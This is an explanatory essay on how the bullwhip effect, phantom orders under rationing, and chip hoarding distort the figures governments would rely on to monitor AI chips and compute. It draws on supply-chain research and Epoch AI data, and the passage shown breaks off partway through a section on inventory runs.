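# How Chip Hoarding and Inflated Orders Distort the Monitoring of AI Compute

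## What it means to count AI chips, and who needs the count

AI compute is the computing capacity available for training and running AI models. For the most capable models, nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres. Many plans for governing AI depend on knowing how many of these chips exist, who holds them and which are running. This is already hard to know, and it gets harder when chips are scarce, because buyers who fear a shortage order more chips than they want and store chips they aren't using. An outside observer may then overestimate how many chips buyers want or how many are running.

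The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires many small calculations at the same time. Training an AI model requires much the same thing. The main alternative is a custom chip that a company designs for a narrower job, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). According to the OECD's overview *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, only the largest technology firms have put custom chips into service so far, because the upfront cost of designing and making them is so high.

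### From a design to a user

Nvidia designs its GPUs but owns no chip factory. It sends each design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, and that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI GPUs at over 80%, and cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's AI chips use TSMC's technology. TSMC depends on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The foundry makes wafers, discs of silicon that are cut into dies, the bare pieces that do the calculating.

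To become an AI chip, a die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make practically all of this memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to the rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one chip. TSMC does most of this packaging, under the label CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), though Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it was also expanding packaging capacity with Amkor and SPIL.

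Server makers then build the chips into machines. Foxconn has nearly 40% of the world market for AI servers, according to Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes 'High Double-Digit' AI Server Growth*, and TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) also lists Wistron and Quanta. Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own brands. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips usually come in racks of 72 GPUs. The buyers of these racks are typically cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out the machines. The largest, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, accounted for $49 billion of the $89 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the quarter it reported in August 2026, according to CIO Dive. The final user, perhaps an AI developer in another country, sends work to the chips over a network.

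Chips move down this chain and orders move up it, often through a middleman. Google orders its TPUs from Broadcom, another chip designer, which does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, its direct customers include server makers and distributors, so a chip that Nvidia records as sold to a server maker may be on its way to a cloud company. The firm that knows best how many chips left the factory may therefore be unable to tell from its own sales where they ended up.

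Supply along the chain also grows slowly, even when companies invest in more factories. Advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM have all been scarce relative to demand since 2023, according to *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. One of the agreements that Nvidia announced in November 2026 was with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates (the small boards on which packaged chips sit), and the companies aim to have the extra capacity in place in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia's annual report describes placing orders that it cannot cancel, earlier than its usual lead times (the delays between placing an order and receiving the goods) would require, and paying premiums or deposits to secure supply. Nvidia therefore buys early out of worry about supply, as do the cloud companies at the end of the chain.

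### Why chips look easier to govern than data or algorithms

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full argument that governments should regulate AI through compute. The paper has nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, who credit Tim Hwang with an early version of the argument in 2018. They argue that compute suits this purpose because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms produce it.

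AI supercomputers are detectable mostly because of their size. One takes tens of thousands of chips, in a building that can cover several football fields. A cluster that Amazon announced, with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs permits and a large allocation of power, and it shows up on satellite images. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it.

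Excludability means that whoever possesses a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same second of a chip's time. But anyone can copy a published algorithm very easily, without taking it away from anyone else. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but can't measure a research team's talent that way. Because so few firms make the chips, a rule that binds a handful of companies covers almost the whole supply. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four of their properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability, and concentration of supply. They don't rate data or algorithms "high" on any of them. Data rates "low" for detectability and concentration of supply, and algorithms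 rate "low" for detectability and excludability.

Most of this is persuasive for a chip in a known building, but governments seldom observe chips on site. They work from order books, company accounts, customs forms and whatever owners choose to report, each of which measures something slightly different. The concentration that makes the chip supply governable also makes it slow to expand, which gives buyers a reason to over-order and stockpile. Sastry and colleagues observe that companies with budgets in the billions wait months or years for large orders. They rightly treat these waits as a sign of how much developers value compute, but these are also the conditions in which counts start to become inaccurate.

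### What counts as one chip

Counts of AI chips are comparable only if they use the same unit, and even Nvidia's own figures can mislead. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. Epoch AI worked out that the total was 3 million GPUs in the usual sense of the word. A reader who missed the small print on Huang's slide would have overestimated shipments by a factor of two, even if no buyer had hoarded chips.

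Chips also differ a great deal in power. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any AI chip's capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated chip sales, calculates it in this way:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the size of the numbers in the calculation. Leading laboratories now use numbers this small for much of their work. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, counts as about 0.26, so nearly four of them match one H100. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

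The unit is convenient but has known faults. It relies on paper specifications, and actual performance can fall short of them for reasons that vary from chip to chip. Using a different measure of speed can also change the ratio between two designs, although Epoch AI finds that in most cases the choice makes no difference. These errors are probably tolerable for oversight. However, the unit does not resolve a more basic ambiguity about what has to happen to a chip before it is counted.

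### Five answers for one buyer

Suppose a company has ordered 1,000 chips. Its suppliers have finished 700 and shipped 650. The company has received 600 and has 400 installed and switched on. How much compute does it have?

| Figure | What it counts | This buyer | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Chips the buyer has asked for | 1,000 | The buyer and its suppliers |
| Produced | Finished chips made for the buyer, wherever they are | 700 | The foundry, the packaging firm and the designer |
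| Shipped | Chips that have left the supplier for the buyer | 650 | The supplier, and customs if they cross a border |
| Held | Chips in the buyer's possession | 600 | The buyer |
| Running | Chips the buyer has installed and powered | 400 | Whoever operates the data centre |

All five answers are honest, but the largest is two and a half times the smallest. Converting to H100-equivalents does not change this ratio. If the chips are TPUv7s, the buyer has ordered 2,300 H100-equivalents and is running 920.

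The gaps have different causes. Three hundred of the ordered chips have not been made. The factory may not have got to them yet, or the buyer may never have wanted them, and the order form looks the same in both cases. If the buyer cancelled them, the compute it has now would not change. Another 50 chips have been made but are in a supplier's warehouse, and 50 more are in transit. The last 200 are idle chips, which the buyer has received but has not installed and powered. The buyer may be waiting for electricity or a building, or keeping the chips for a shortage it expects next year.

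Each gap has occurred in practice. Manufacturing Dive reported that in August 2026 Huang told investors Nvidia had secured enough supply for revenue to grow by 70% in its next fiscal year, and that this still fell short of demand. The gap between produced and shipped opened abruptly in April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for that market. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, partly for H20 chips it had already made but could no longer expect to sell, and partly for supplies it had committed to buy.

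The gap between chips shipped and chips running affects the best public data. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are "delivered and ready for installation or use", and warns that they may not be online yet. This is sensible because sales can be traced through company accounts and installations mostly can't. But anyone who quotes the total as the amount of compute in use worldwide is misreading it.

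The number of chips held also diverges from the number shipped over time, because owners scrap old chips and resell some of them. A company can also hold chips that it bought second-hand or through a smuggler, which no designer recorded as a sale to that company. A chip counts as "running" if it is installed in a machine and has power, even if it is waiting for work.

None of the five figures shows who benefits from a chip. If the imaginary buyer is a cloud company, it may rent 300 of its 400 running chips to a developer abroad. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI development happens on rented chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI clusters, cautions that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. Epoch AI therefore tracks owners and users separately, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer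 uses from the compute it owns. To know what a particular developer could train, an observer needs the cloud company's rental records as well as a count of its chips.

### Who needs which figure

Hardware-based oversight means rules and checks on AI that work through the production, ownership, location or use of chips. Different kinds of this oversight require different rows of the table.

Export licensing officials need to know how many chips a supplier has shipped to each customer, and whether the customer still holds them. Governments that require owners to report large clusters, as a since-revoked US order of October 2023 did, need to know about chips held in one place and ready to run. A chip registry, which tracks each identified chip from factory to disposal, must start with a complete list of chips produced and be updated as they change hands. Parties to an international agreement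 to limit AI compute would each want evidence of what the others hold and run, including anything they would rather not declare.

No scheme on this list depends directly on the number of chips ordered, but orders are often the earliest information available outside the industry, and they shape forecasts of how many chips will exist in a year or two. A shortage gives buyers reasons to inflate some of the five figures and conceal others, so we need to ask which ones hoarding distorts and by how much.

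## The bullwhip effect: why orders swing more than use

Of the five figures, the number of chips ordered is the furthest from the number in use, and it would be unreliable even if no buyer hoarded chips. A shop that sells about 100 units a week may order 80 one week and 130 the next, and its wholesaler's orders to the factory may swing even more. Supply chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

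Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, gave the definition that most later work uses. A buyer's orders to its supplier tend to have a larger variance than the buyer's own sales, and the distortion grows further up the chain, towards the factory. (Variance is the average squared distance of a series of numbers from its mean.) The usual measure for one firm is a ratio:

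bullwhip ratio = variance of the firm's orders to suppliers ÷ variance of its sales to customers

A firm amplifies swings if its ratio is above 1 and smooths them if it is below 1. Because variance squares each distance from the average, a ratio of 4 means that orders typically swing twice as far as sales. The average level of orders does not affect the ratio, so a firm with a ratio of 4 may still order exactly as much as it sells over several years. The bullwhip effect therefore makes orders misleading at any given moment, but the long-run total may still be right.

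### From case studies to the beer game

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, described the effect through case studies in his book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). He thought the swings came from the organisations' own structure and policies. The name came later from Procter & Gamble. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, recounts how the company's executives examined orders for Pampers nappies. Babies use nappies at a steady rate and shop sales fluctuated only modestly, but distributors' orders varied a lot, and Procter & Gamble's own orders for materials varied even more. Hewlett-Packard found the same pattern in its printers. Resellers' orders swung more than their sales, and the printer division's orders for integrated circuits swung even more.

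*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in a journal in 1989) studied the effect in a laboratory using the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT had developed for teaching. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders that arrive from below and place an order with the player above, and the beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on.

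Sterman analysed eleven games with 44 players, including MIT students and business executives. When weekly demand at the shop rose by 4 cases, the factory's weekly orders rose by 28, to an average peak of 32. The variance of factory orders averaged 5.5 times that of retail orders. The teams' costs were about ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

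After each game, the organisers asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that climbed to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Some didn't believe the true pattern when they saw it. An analyst who tries to infer demand for AI compute from the order book of a packaging firm or a memory maker is in much the same position as the player who ran the factory.

### When orders would simply equal sales

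Sterman attributed the swings to poor judgement. Lee and colleagues asked whether sensible buyers would also produce them, and started with a case in which they wouldn't. A firm checks its stock at regular intervals and orders enough to bring its stock, including goods already on order, up to a target. If the target never changes, each order equals the previous period's sales, so the bullwhip ratio is exactly 1.

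The best target stays constant if four conditions hold. Lee and colleagues relax the conditions one at a time and find one cause of the bullwhip effect each time.

| Condition | What buyers do when it fails | Name of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers do not use past demand to forecast | They treat a rise in sales as a sign of more to come, and raise their target | Demand signal processing |
| Suppliers can always deliver in full, after a fixed lead time | They expect rationing and ask for more than they want | Rationing game |
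| Placing an order has no fixed cost | They save up their needs and order in bulk | Order batching |
| The price never changes | They stock up when it is low and hold back when it is high | Price variations |

AI chips clearly don't meet the first two conditions. Buyers watch demand closely to predict where it will go, and suppliers have been unable to meet all the demand for chips since 2023. Of the four causes, only the rationing game depends on bluffing. It produces phantom orders, which are orders for units the buyer doesn't want delivered. Phantom orders can inflate total orders as well as the swings in orders.

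### How a forecast magnifies a surprise

Demand signal processing is probably the most important of these three for AI chips, because it depends on the lead time. Lee and colleagues model demand like this:

D(t) = d + ρD(t−1) + u(t)

D(t) is demand in period t, d is a constant, and u(t) is a random surprise that averages zero. The number ρ (rho) measures how much of one period's demand carries over to the next, and it lies between 0 and 1 in the cases that matter here. The lead time is ν (nu) periods.

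Suppose that ρ is 0.7 and that sales, which average 100 units, jump from that level to 110. The buyer expects the excess to fade by 30% each period, so it forecasts sales of 7 units above normal in the next period, then 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4. If the lead time is three periods, the stock on hand and on order has to cover four periods of sales. The buyer therefore orders 110 units to replace what it sold, plus about 18 to cover all four forecast increases at once. A 10% rise in sales leads to a 28% rise in orders. Without another surprise, sales in the following period are 107. The buyer then lowers its stock target and orders only about 102 units, fewer than it just sold.

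In general, the next order is

order = D(t) + k × (D(t) − D(t−1)), where k = ρ(1−ρ^(ν+1))/(1−ρ)

Here k is the total revision to the forecast for each unit by which demand has changed, and in the example it is about 1.77. Demand in one period has the same variance as demand in the next, and the correlation between them is ρ. The variance of orders divided by the variance of demand therefore works out as 1 + 2k(1+k)(1−ρ). Substituting for k gives

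bullwhip ratio = 1 + 2ρ(1−ρ^(ν+1))(1−ρ^(ν+2))/(1−ρ)

Lee and colleagues print this result as a difference between two variances, and dividing by the variance of demand turns it into the ratio. They prove that whenever ρ is between 0 and 1, orders vary more than sales, and that the gap widens as the lead time grows. Some values show how fast:

| Carry-over of demand (ρ) | Lead time 0 | Lead time 3 | Lead time 12 |
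|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.55 | 1.85 | 1.86 |
| 0.7 | 1.71 | 3.95 | 5.59 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 3.53 | 11.35 |

A long lead time makes orders swing more when surprises in demand persist, because each extra period of waiting adds another forecast that the buyer must revise now. With a lead time of 12 periods, a single persistent surprise changes 13 forecasts, and all 13 changes go into one order. If surprises fade quickly, a long lead time adds little to the swing, because the buyer has little reason to revise its forecasts for distant periods.

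The largest numbers in the table are the least trustworthy because the proof assumes that buyers can return surplus goods free of charge. Lee and colleagues argue that this assumption makes little difference when the lead time and the carry-over are small and average demand is large compared with the surprises. But with ρ at 0.9 and a lead time of 12, if sales fell from 100 to 85, the formula would have the buyer return about 16 units. A buyer that can't return goods would order nothing and keep the excess, so its orders would swing less than the formula predicts and its stock would stay too high for longer.

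### What this implies for chips

Large orders of AI chips can take months or years to fill, and changes in demand for AI compute tend to last. This combination gives high ratios in the table. A cloud company that must order a year ahead has to revise a year's worth of plans whenever it gets news about AI demand, so its next order may change by far more than its customers' use has. However, the formula can't give an actual ratio for chips, because it assumes that demand fluctuates around a fixed average, and demand for AI compute has been growing quickly.

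Chips also differ from beer and nappies because the final buyer keeps them. A cloud company orders chips to replace old ones and to enlarge its stock, so its orders depend on both the level of use and how fast use is growing. Imagine a company that runs 100,000 chips and retires 20,000 a year. While use is flat, it orders 20,000 a year. If use grows by 10%, it needs another 10,000 chips, and its orders rise by 50%. If use then stays at the new level, orders fall back to about 22,000, although the company is running more chips than ever. A fall in orders therefore need not mean a fall in the use of AI. These swings would happen even with no lead time and no forecasting, and the bullwhip effect adds to them.

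The distortion grows with each tier. When orders from cloud companies jump, a server maker bases its own forecast on them, and the chip designer that supplies it then bases a forecast on the server maker's orders. Lee and colleagues call this "double forecasting" and consider it a key cause of the effect. If each firm's orders are the next firm's demand, the ratios multiply. In Sterman's games the average variance of orders rose by factors of about 1.7, 2.0 and 1.6 from one tier to the next, or about 5.4 in total. The makers of memory and substrates are several tiers away from the AI developers whose use of chips drives demand, so their order books should be especially poor evidence of that use.

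### Batches and price changes

Order batching can make monthly orders vary far more than use, but this does little harm to most counts made over long periods. Suppose ten firms each use about 100 chips a month, with a standard deviation of 20, and each orders once every three months. Under the formulas of Lee and colleagues, the variance of monthly orders is 51 times that of use if the firms choose their ordering months at random, and 501 times if they all order in the same month. If the supplier could spread the firms as evenly as possible, the variance would still be 6 times that of use, because ten firms don't divide into three equal groups. With nine firms, three ordering each month, the extra variance would vanish. In practice orders tend to bunch, because many companies run their planning software on the same monthly cycle and salespeople rush to meet quarterly targets. Some manufacturers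 receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

Adding up orders over whole quarters would remove nearly all of the distortion in this example. Orders for AI chips are also lumpy, because a company that fills a new data centre needs thousands of chips at about the same time. A single month of orders is therefore a poor measure of demand, but batching distorts an annual total much less.

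Price changes have longer-lasting effects. Lee and colleagues consider a buyer whose supplier alternates between a low price and a high one. The buyer does best to stock up when the price is low and keep little stock when it is high (100 and 30 units in their illustration). After each discount, the buyer orders nothing for several periods while its customers keep buying as before. Jin (2016), in *Essays in Supply Chain Management*, found this pattern among drug distributors, who bought heavily during a manufacturer's promotions and seldom passed the discount on. Consumers' overall demand did not rise, so the manufacturer had paid for a surge in orders that reflected no increase in use. Buyers of AI chips who expect a price rise or a legal limit have the same reason to buy early.

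### Sound planning or bad judgement?

Lee and colleagues show that rational buyers can create a bullwhip effect, but this does not prove that real buyers are rational. Sterman attributed the effect to people paying too little attention to what they have already ordered. He compares this to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. He estimated that players, on average, took account of only 34% of the goods they had on order. They kept ordering during the shortage, and the goods then all arrived together.

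Lee and colleagues accept that this is part of what happens in the game, but they point out that Sterman's players did not know the pattern of demand, so it was reasonable to treat a jump in orders as a sign that demand had changed. The two explanations lead to different remedies, since better training might correct bad judgement but would not reduce swings that come from good planning.

*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2003) tested this by removing all four rational causes. The 44 players, business students at the University of Minnesota, used a computer version of the game. Customer demand each week was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and the experimenters wrote this on a board for everyone to see. The factory had unlimited supply, prices were fixed and orders cost nothing to place. A rational player would have passed on each order unchanged.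 Instead, the variance of orders rose in 82% of the comparisons between one tier and the next, where chance alone would give about 50%. All 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock. In a second group, who could see everyone's stock levels, 42 of 44 players made the same mistake.

Bad judgement is therefore enough to cause the effect. It may have caused most of it in Sterman's games, because the variance grew from tier to tier by almost the same factors in both experiments (about 1.7, 2.1 and 1.5 in the later one). That comparison is only suggestive, because the players and the demand patterns were different.

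Croson and Donohue repeated their first experiment with members of a professional society of operations managers and found the same patterns. But the beer game differs from a real purchasing department, and Sterman himself thinks it "not credible that individual managers forget that they have goods on order". He attributes the real-world problem to the market as a whole. Each firm knows its own outstanding orders but not its competitors', so all of them may respond to the same shortage as if they were alone. He names electronic components among the markets most prone to this kind of instability. This explanation seems to fit AI chips better than forgetfulness does, because a few very large buyers compete for the same supply and don't publish their order books.

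### How common the effect is in real data

The evidence from actual companies is weaker than the experiments suggest. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) used US industry-level data to test whether the flow of goods into an industry varied more than its sales. It did in wholesale trade, but generally did not in retail or in most manufacturing industries. These results fit poorly with the theory's textbook examples, which come from shops and their suppliers.

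Seasonal demand explained much of why some industries showed no bullwhip effect. A toy shop can predict the Christmas rush and build up stock through the autumn, so its orders vary less over the year than its sales. This smoothing offsets the amplification of unexpected changes in demand. Cachon and colleagues found that industries with highly seasonal demand tended to smooth and the others tended to amplify. They found a bullwhip effect in 39 of 75 industries with the seasonal pattern left in the data, and in 61 after removing it.

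Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied individual firms using the quarterly accounts of US public companies from 1974 to 2008. Their final sample had 4,297 firms in retail, wholesale, manufacturing and mining, though their abstract gives 4,689. Accounts don't list orders, so they used a firm's cost of goods sold as a proxy for demand, and that cost plus the change in its inventory as a proxy for orders.

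On this measure, 65% of firms had a bullwhip effect. The variance of orders exceeded the variance of demand by 15.8% on average, but the median was only 6.7%. Firms differed widely, and fewer than a quarter fell between half and twice the average. For retailers as a group, orders varied slightly less than demand, while for manufacturers the variance of orders was 19.6% higher. Makers of electronic equipment, a category that includes chipmakers in US statistics, averaged 28.9%, one of the highest figures of any industry. Teradyne, which makes automatic test equipment for electronics firms, reached 64% with practically no seasonal pattern.

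Bray and Mendelson added their firms together in steps to find out why the industry data showed so little amplification. The average excess fell from 15.8% for single firms to 5.5% for narrowly defined industries, 1.2% for broader ones and −1.7% for the broadest. One firm's unexpected surge often coincides with another's slump, so the two cancel in the total. Seasonal swings don't cancel, because they reach the firms in an industry at the same time, as Christmas does for toy shops. Adding firms together therefore hides the amplification and keeps the smoothing. This convincingly reconciles the two studies, so the industry figures don't refute the effect in individual firms.

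Both forces that hide the effect should be weak for AI chips. Data centres have no obvious seasonal peak like Christmas. A handful of cloud companies place a large share of the orders, and they react to the same news about models and shortages, so their surges are more likely to add up than to cancel out. Orders for AI chips very likely swing more than use, though none of these studies measured AI chip orders.

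The size of the effect is uncertain. An average of 16% per firm is far below the 60% or more per tier in Sterman's games, and Bray and Mendelson found that the average fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008. Four electronics firms in a row, each with the industry's average of 28.9%, would multiply the variance by about 2.8. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* used data from both ends of the links among 5,494 US buyers and suppliers, and found an average ratio of 1.90. For ordinary times, a multiple of two or three across the whole chain seems a better guess than the 5.4 of Sterman's students and executives. In a severe shortage, the rationing game could push it well above that.

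### Orders are not output

Almost all of these company figures share a weakness that matters a great deal for counting chips. Jin notes that the theory compares orders with demand, while most empirical studies compare goods received with goods sold, and that one comparison may not be a good substitute for the other. When supply is unlimited, a firm receives what it orders, so the difference hardly matters. In a shortage, a firm may order 1,000 chips and receive 600, and Bray and Mendelson's method would record only the 600.

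*In search of intra-industry bullwhips* (Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt, 2017) splits the usual bullwhip ratio into three, using a method also set out in Jin's dissertation, to separate the steps inside an industry at which the swings could arise. The first ratio is the variance of a firm's shipments divided by the variance of the demand it faces. The second does the same for its output and its shipments, and the third for its orders to suppliers and its output. Multiplied together, they give the usual ratio. If a chip factory had ratios of 0.9, 0.8 and 4, the variance of its orders for materials would be almost three times that of the demand it faces, yet its output would vary less than that demand. A factory already running at full capacity would plausibly look like this, because a surge in customers' orders can lengthen its queue but can't make it produce more wafers that month.

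The theorem of Lee and colleagues is about orders, and it does not imply that a count of finished goods is wrong. If a foundry has made 700 of the 1,000 chips a customer ordered, an inspector with access to its production records can count 700, however much the orders have swung. Orders can still mislead anyone who uses them to forecast next year's supply, and they can affect later production if a supplier builds a new factory in response to a surge that soon fades.

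## Phantom orders and hoarding: two behaviours that spoil different figures

In a shortage, a buyer who needs 1,000 chips this year might order 2,000 because it expects the supplier to deliver only half of every order. The extra 1,000, which it doesn't want delivered, are a phantom order. Another buyer with the same needs might order 2,000 and want all of them, because it fears there will be none to buy next year. That buyer is hoarding, which means taking delivery of more chips than it needs now for fear of later scarcity, price rises or legal limits.

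The two buyers' orders look the same, but their behaviour distorts different figures. The bluffing buyer orders 2,000 chips but wants only 1,000. If it receives and installs 1,000, its order overstates its demand, but the counts of chips shipped, held and running are all correct. The hoarder wants all 2,000 chips it orders. If it receives them all but installs only 1,000, its order is accurate, and so are the records of chips shipped and held, but anyone who uses those records to measure compute in use will overestimate it by a factor of two.

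Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction between deceit and hoarding in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*. In their example, a shop that orders two weeks' worth of goods is being deceitful if it hopes to receive one week's worth, and hoarding if it orders the extra because it expects next week's shelves to be bare.

### Why honest buyers lose out

Phantom orders come from the rationing game that Lee and colleagues describe. Suppose four buyers need 100 chips each, but the supplier has only 300 and divides them in proportion to orders.

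| What the buyers order | Total ordered | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 each | 400 | 75 each |
| 200 by one buyer, 100 by each of the others | 500 | 120 for the bluffer, 60 for each of the others |
| 200 each | 800 | 75 each |

If only one buyer inflates its order, it gains at the others' expense. If every buyer does, nobody gains, and deliveries are the same as they would have been with honest orders. But the order book then overstates the shortage fivefold, because the supplier has unfilled orders for 500 chips when the buyers are short of only 100 in total.

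Buyers may inflate their orders beyond 200. If the other three order 100 each, a buyer who wants exactly 100 should order 150. If the others order 150 each, it should order 225. Its best order is always one and a half times what each of the others orders, so the orders never settle. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) found that proportional sharing may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of orders that no buyer would want to change on its own. A buyer can then justify an order of any size above its real need.

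Buyers are restrained by the risk of receiving everything they asked for. Lee and colleagues include this risk by making supply uncertain. In their model, identical buyers place orders before anyone knows how much the supplier will produce. Each pays a cost p for every unit it falls short and a cost h for every unit left over. They prove that, in equilibrium, buyers who may face rationing order at least as much as they would with unlimited supply, and normally more. At the order that would be best with unlimited supply, the risk of a surplus exactly balances the risk of running short, so ordering slightly more adds almost nothing to a buyer's expected cost. Buyers therefore gain by exaggerating a little, because a larger order wins a larger share if a shortage comes.

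A simpler case shows what determines the size of the exaggeration. Assume that each buyer knows it needs 100 chips, and that supply will either be short, with probability s, or large enough to fill every order. The equilibrium condition of Lee and colleagues then reduces to

order = m × (N−1)/N × (s × p) / ((1−s) × h)

as long as the result is above 100. N is the number of buyers, and m is the supply per buyer in a shortage, which is 75 in the example. If shortage and plenty are equally likely and a missing chip costs four times as much as a surplus one, each buyer orders 225. If a missing chip costs eight times as much, each orders 450. The 100 chips that the buyer really needs don't appear in the formula at all. Lee and colleagues warn that in a rationing game, order data may have "little or even negative" value as information, and in this case an observer could learn almost nothing about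 need from the size of an order.

If buyers can cancel or return unwanted chips for free, h in the formula is close to zero and orders grow without limit. Lee and colleagues blame free returns and generous cancellation policies for much of the gaming, and they describe a common contract that limits it. The buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then buy the amount in its last forecast.

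Exaggeration can also compound at each tier of the supply chain. If cloud companies double their orders to a server maker, and the server maker doubles its own orders to a chip designer for the same reason, the designer receives orders for four times as many chips as the cloud companies want.

For a long time, there was little evidence that real companies do this. Bray and colleagues reviewed the cases that earlier researchers had cited and found suspicion but no proof. Managers at Hewlett-Packard and IBM could not tell whether a rise in orders was real demand or phantom orders from resellers. A Cisco executive said of its customers' duplicate orders, "We knew there were multiple orders. We just didn't know the magnitude." A study of a Spanish supermarket looked for gaming and concluded that it was probably insignificant. Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Cisco had their complete order books and still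 couldn't separate out the phantom orders, so an outsider with less information is unlikely to do better while a shortage lasts.

### Allocation rules that remove the reason to lie

Proportional sharing encourages buyers to inflate their orders, but a supplier can choose another rule. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere found that buyers order more than they need under a broad class of allocation rules, but exactly what they need under another class.

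Uniform allocation gives buyers no reason to inflate their orders. The supplier offers every buyer an equal share. Anyone who ordered less than that gets the whole order, and the other buyers divide what remains equally. Suppose the four buyers need 40, 100, 100 and 160 chips, and supply is again 300. The smallest buyer gets 40 and the other three get about 87 each. The buyer who needs 160 would still get about 87 if it ordered 1,000. Lexicographic allocation also works. The supplier ranks the buyers and fills their orders in turn until it runs out. A buyer near the front who orders twice what it needs will receive all of it and must pay for it.

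Uniform allocation brings honest orders, but it gives the buyer who needs 160 chips no more than buyers who need 100, even if that buyer would make far better use of the extra chips. Cachon and Lariviere prove that no rule that brings honest orders also maximises the buyers' total profits. They also show that a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that encourages inflated orders, and that switching to one that brings honest orders can reduce the profits of the supplier and even of the buyers. A chip designer may therefore have little interest in making its order book more accurate for outside observers.

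A third approach, which car makers call "turn-and-earn", ignores current orders and allocates goods by past sales. Lee and colleagues report that General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard used it for scarce products. Lariviere and Cachon's *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* shows that it leads dealers to push up their sales when demand is slack, to earn a larger allocation later. If a chip designer rewarded past purchases in the same way to prevent phantom orders, a cloud company might hoard chips it had no room for, to protect its future share.

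Most of these results assume that buyers don't compete for the same customers, but the largest buyers of AI chips do. Liu (2012), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, shows that uniform allocation no longer guarantees honest orders when two buyers are rivals. In one of Liu's examples (with the quantities multiplied by 1,000), the stronger buyer would order 367 units and the weaker one 117 if supply were unlimited. If the supplier has 520 units, which is enough for both, the weaker buyer still does better by ordering half. It receives 260 units, which limits its rival to the other 260 and raises its own profit by about 50%.

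In *Allocation with demand competition*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2017) found that uniform, proportional and lexicographic allocation all lead to stable orders between two rivals if no buyer may order more than the supplier's total capacity. But stable orders can still be inflated. With the same limit in the four-buyer example, proportional sharing would lead each buyer to order the full 300 chips, and total orders would settle at 1,200, three times the real need.

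### Inventory runs: hoarding without a lie

Bray and colleagues report what they call the first hard evidence that buyers game a rationing system, and the buyers they studied had no reason to lie. They examined 73 large stores of China's sixth-largest supermarket chain and the Shanghai warehouse that supplied them. Their data cover 3,251 products, counting an item once for each store that sold it, over 1,370 days between April 2011 and December 2014. About 14 months of order and shipment data are missing because an Excel file was lost.

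The warehouse filled orders on a first-come, first-served basis. It filled all but 1.2% of them either completely or not at all. A store that doubled its order could therefore expect double the goods or nothing, which made phantom orders pointless. But the staff who placed the orders could see how much of each item the warehouse had left.

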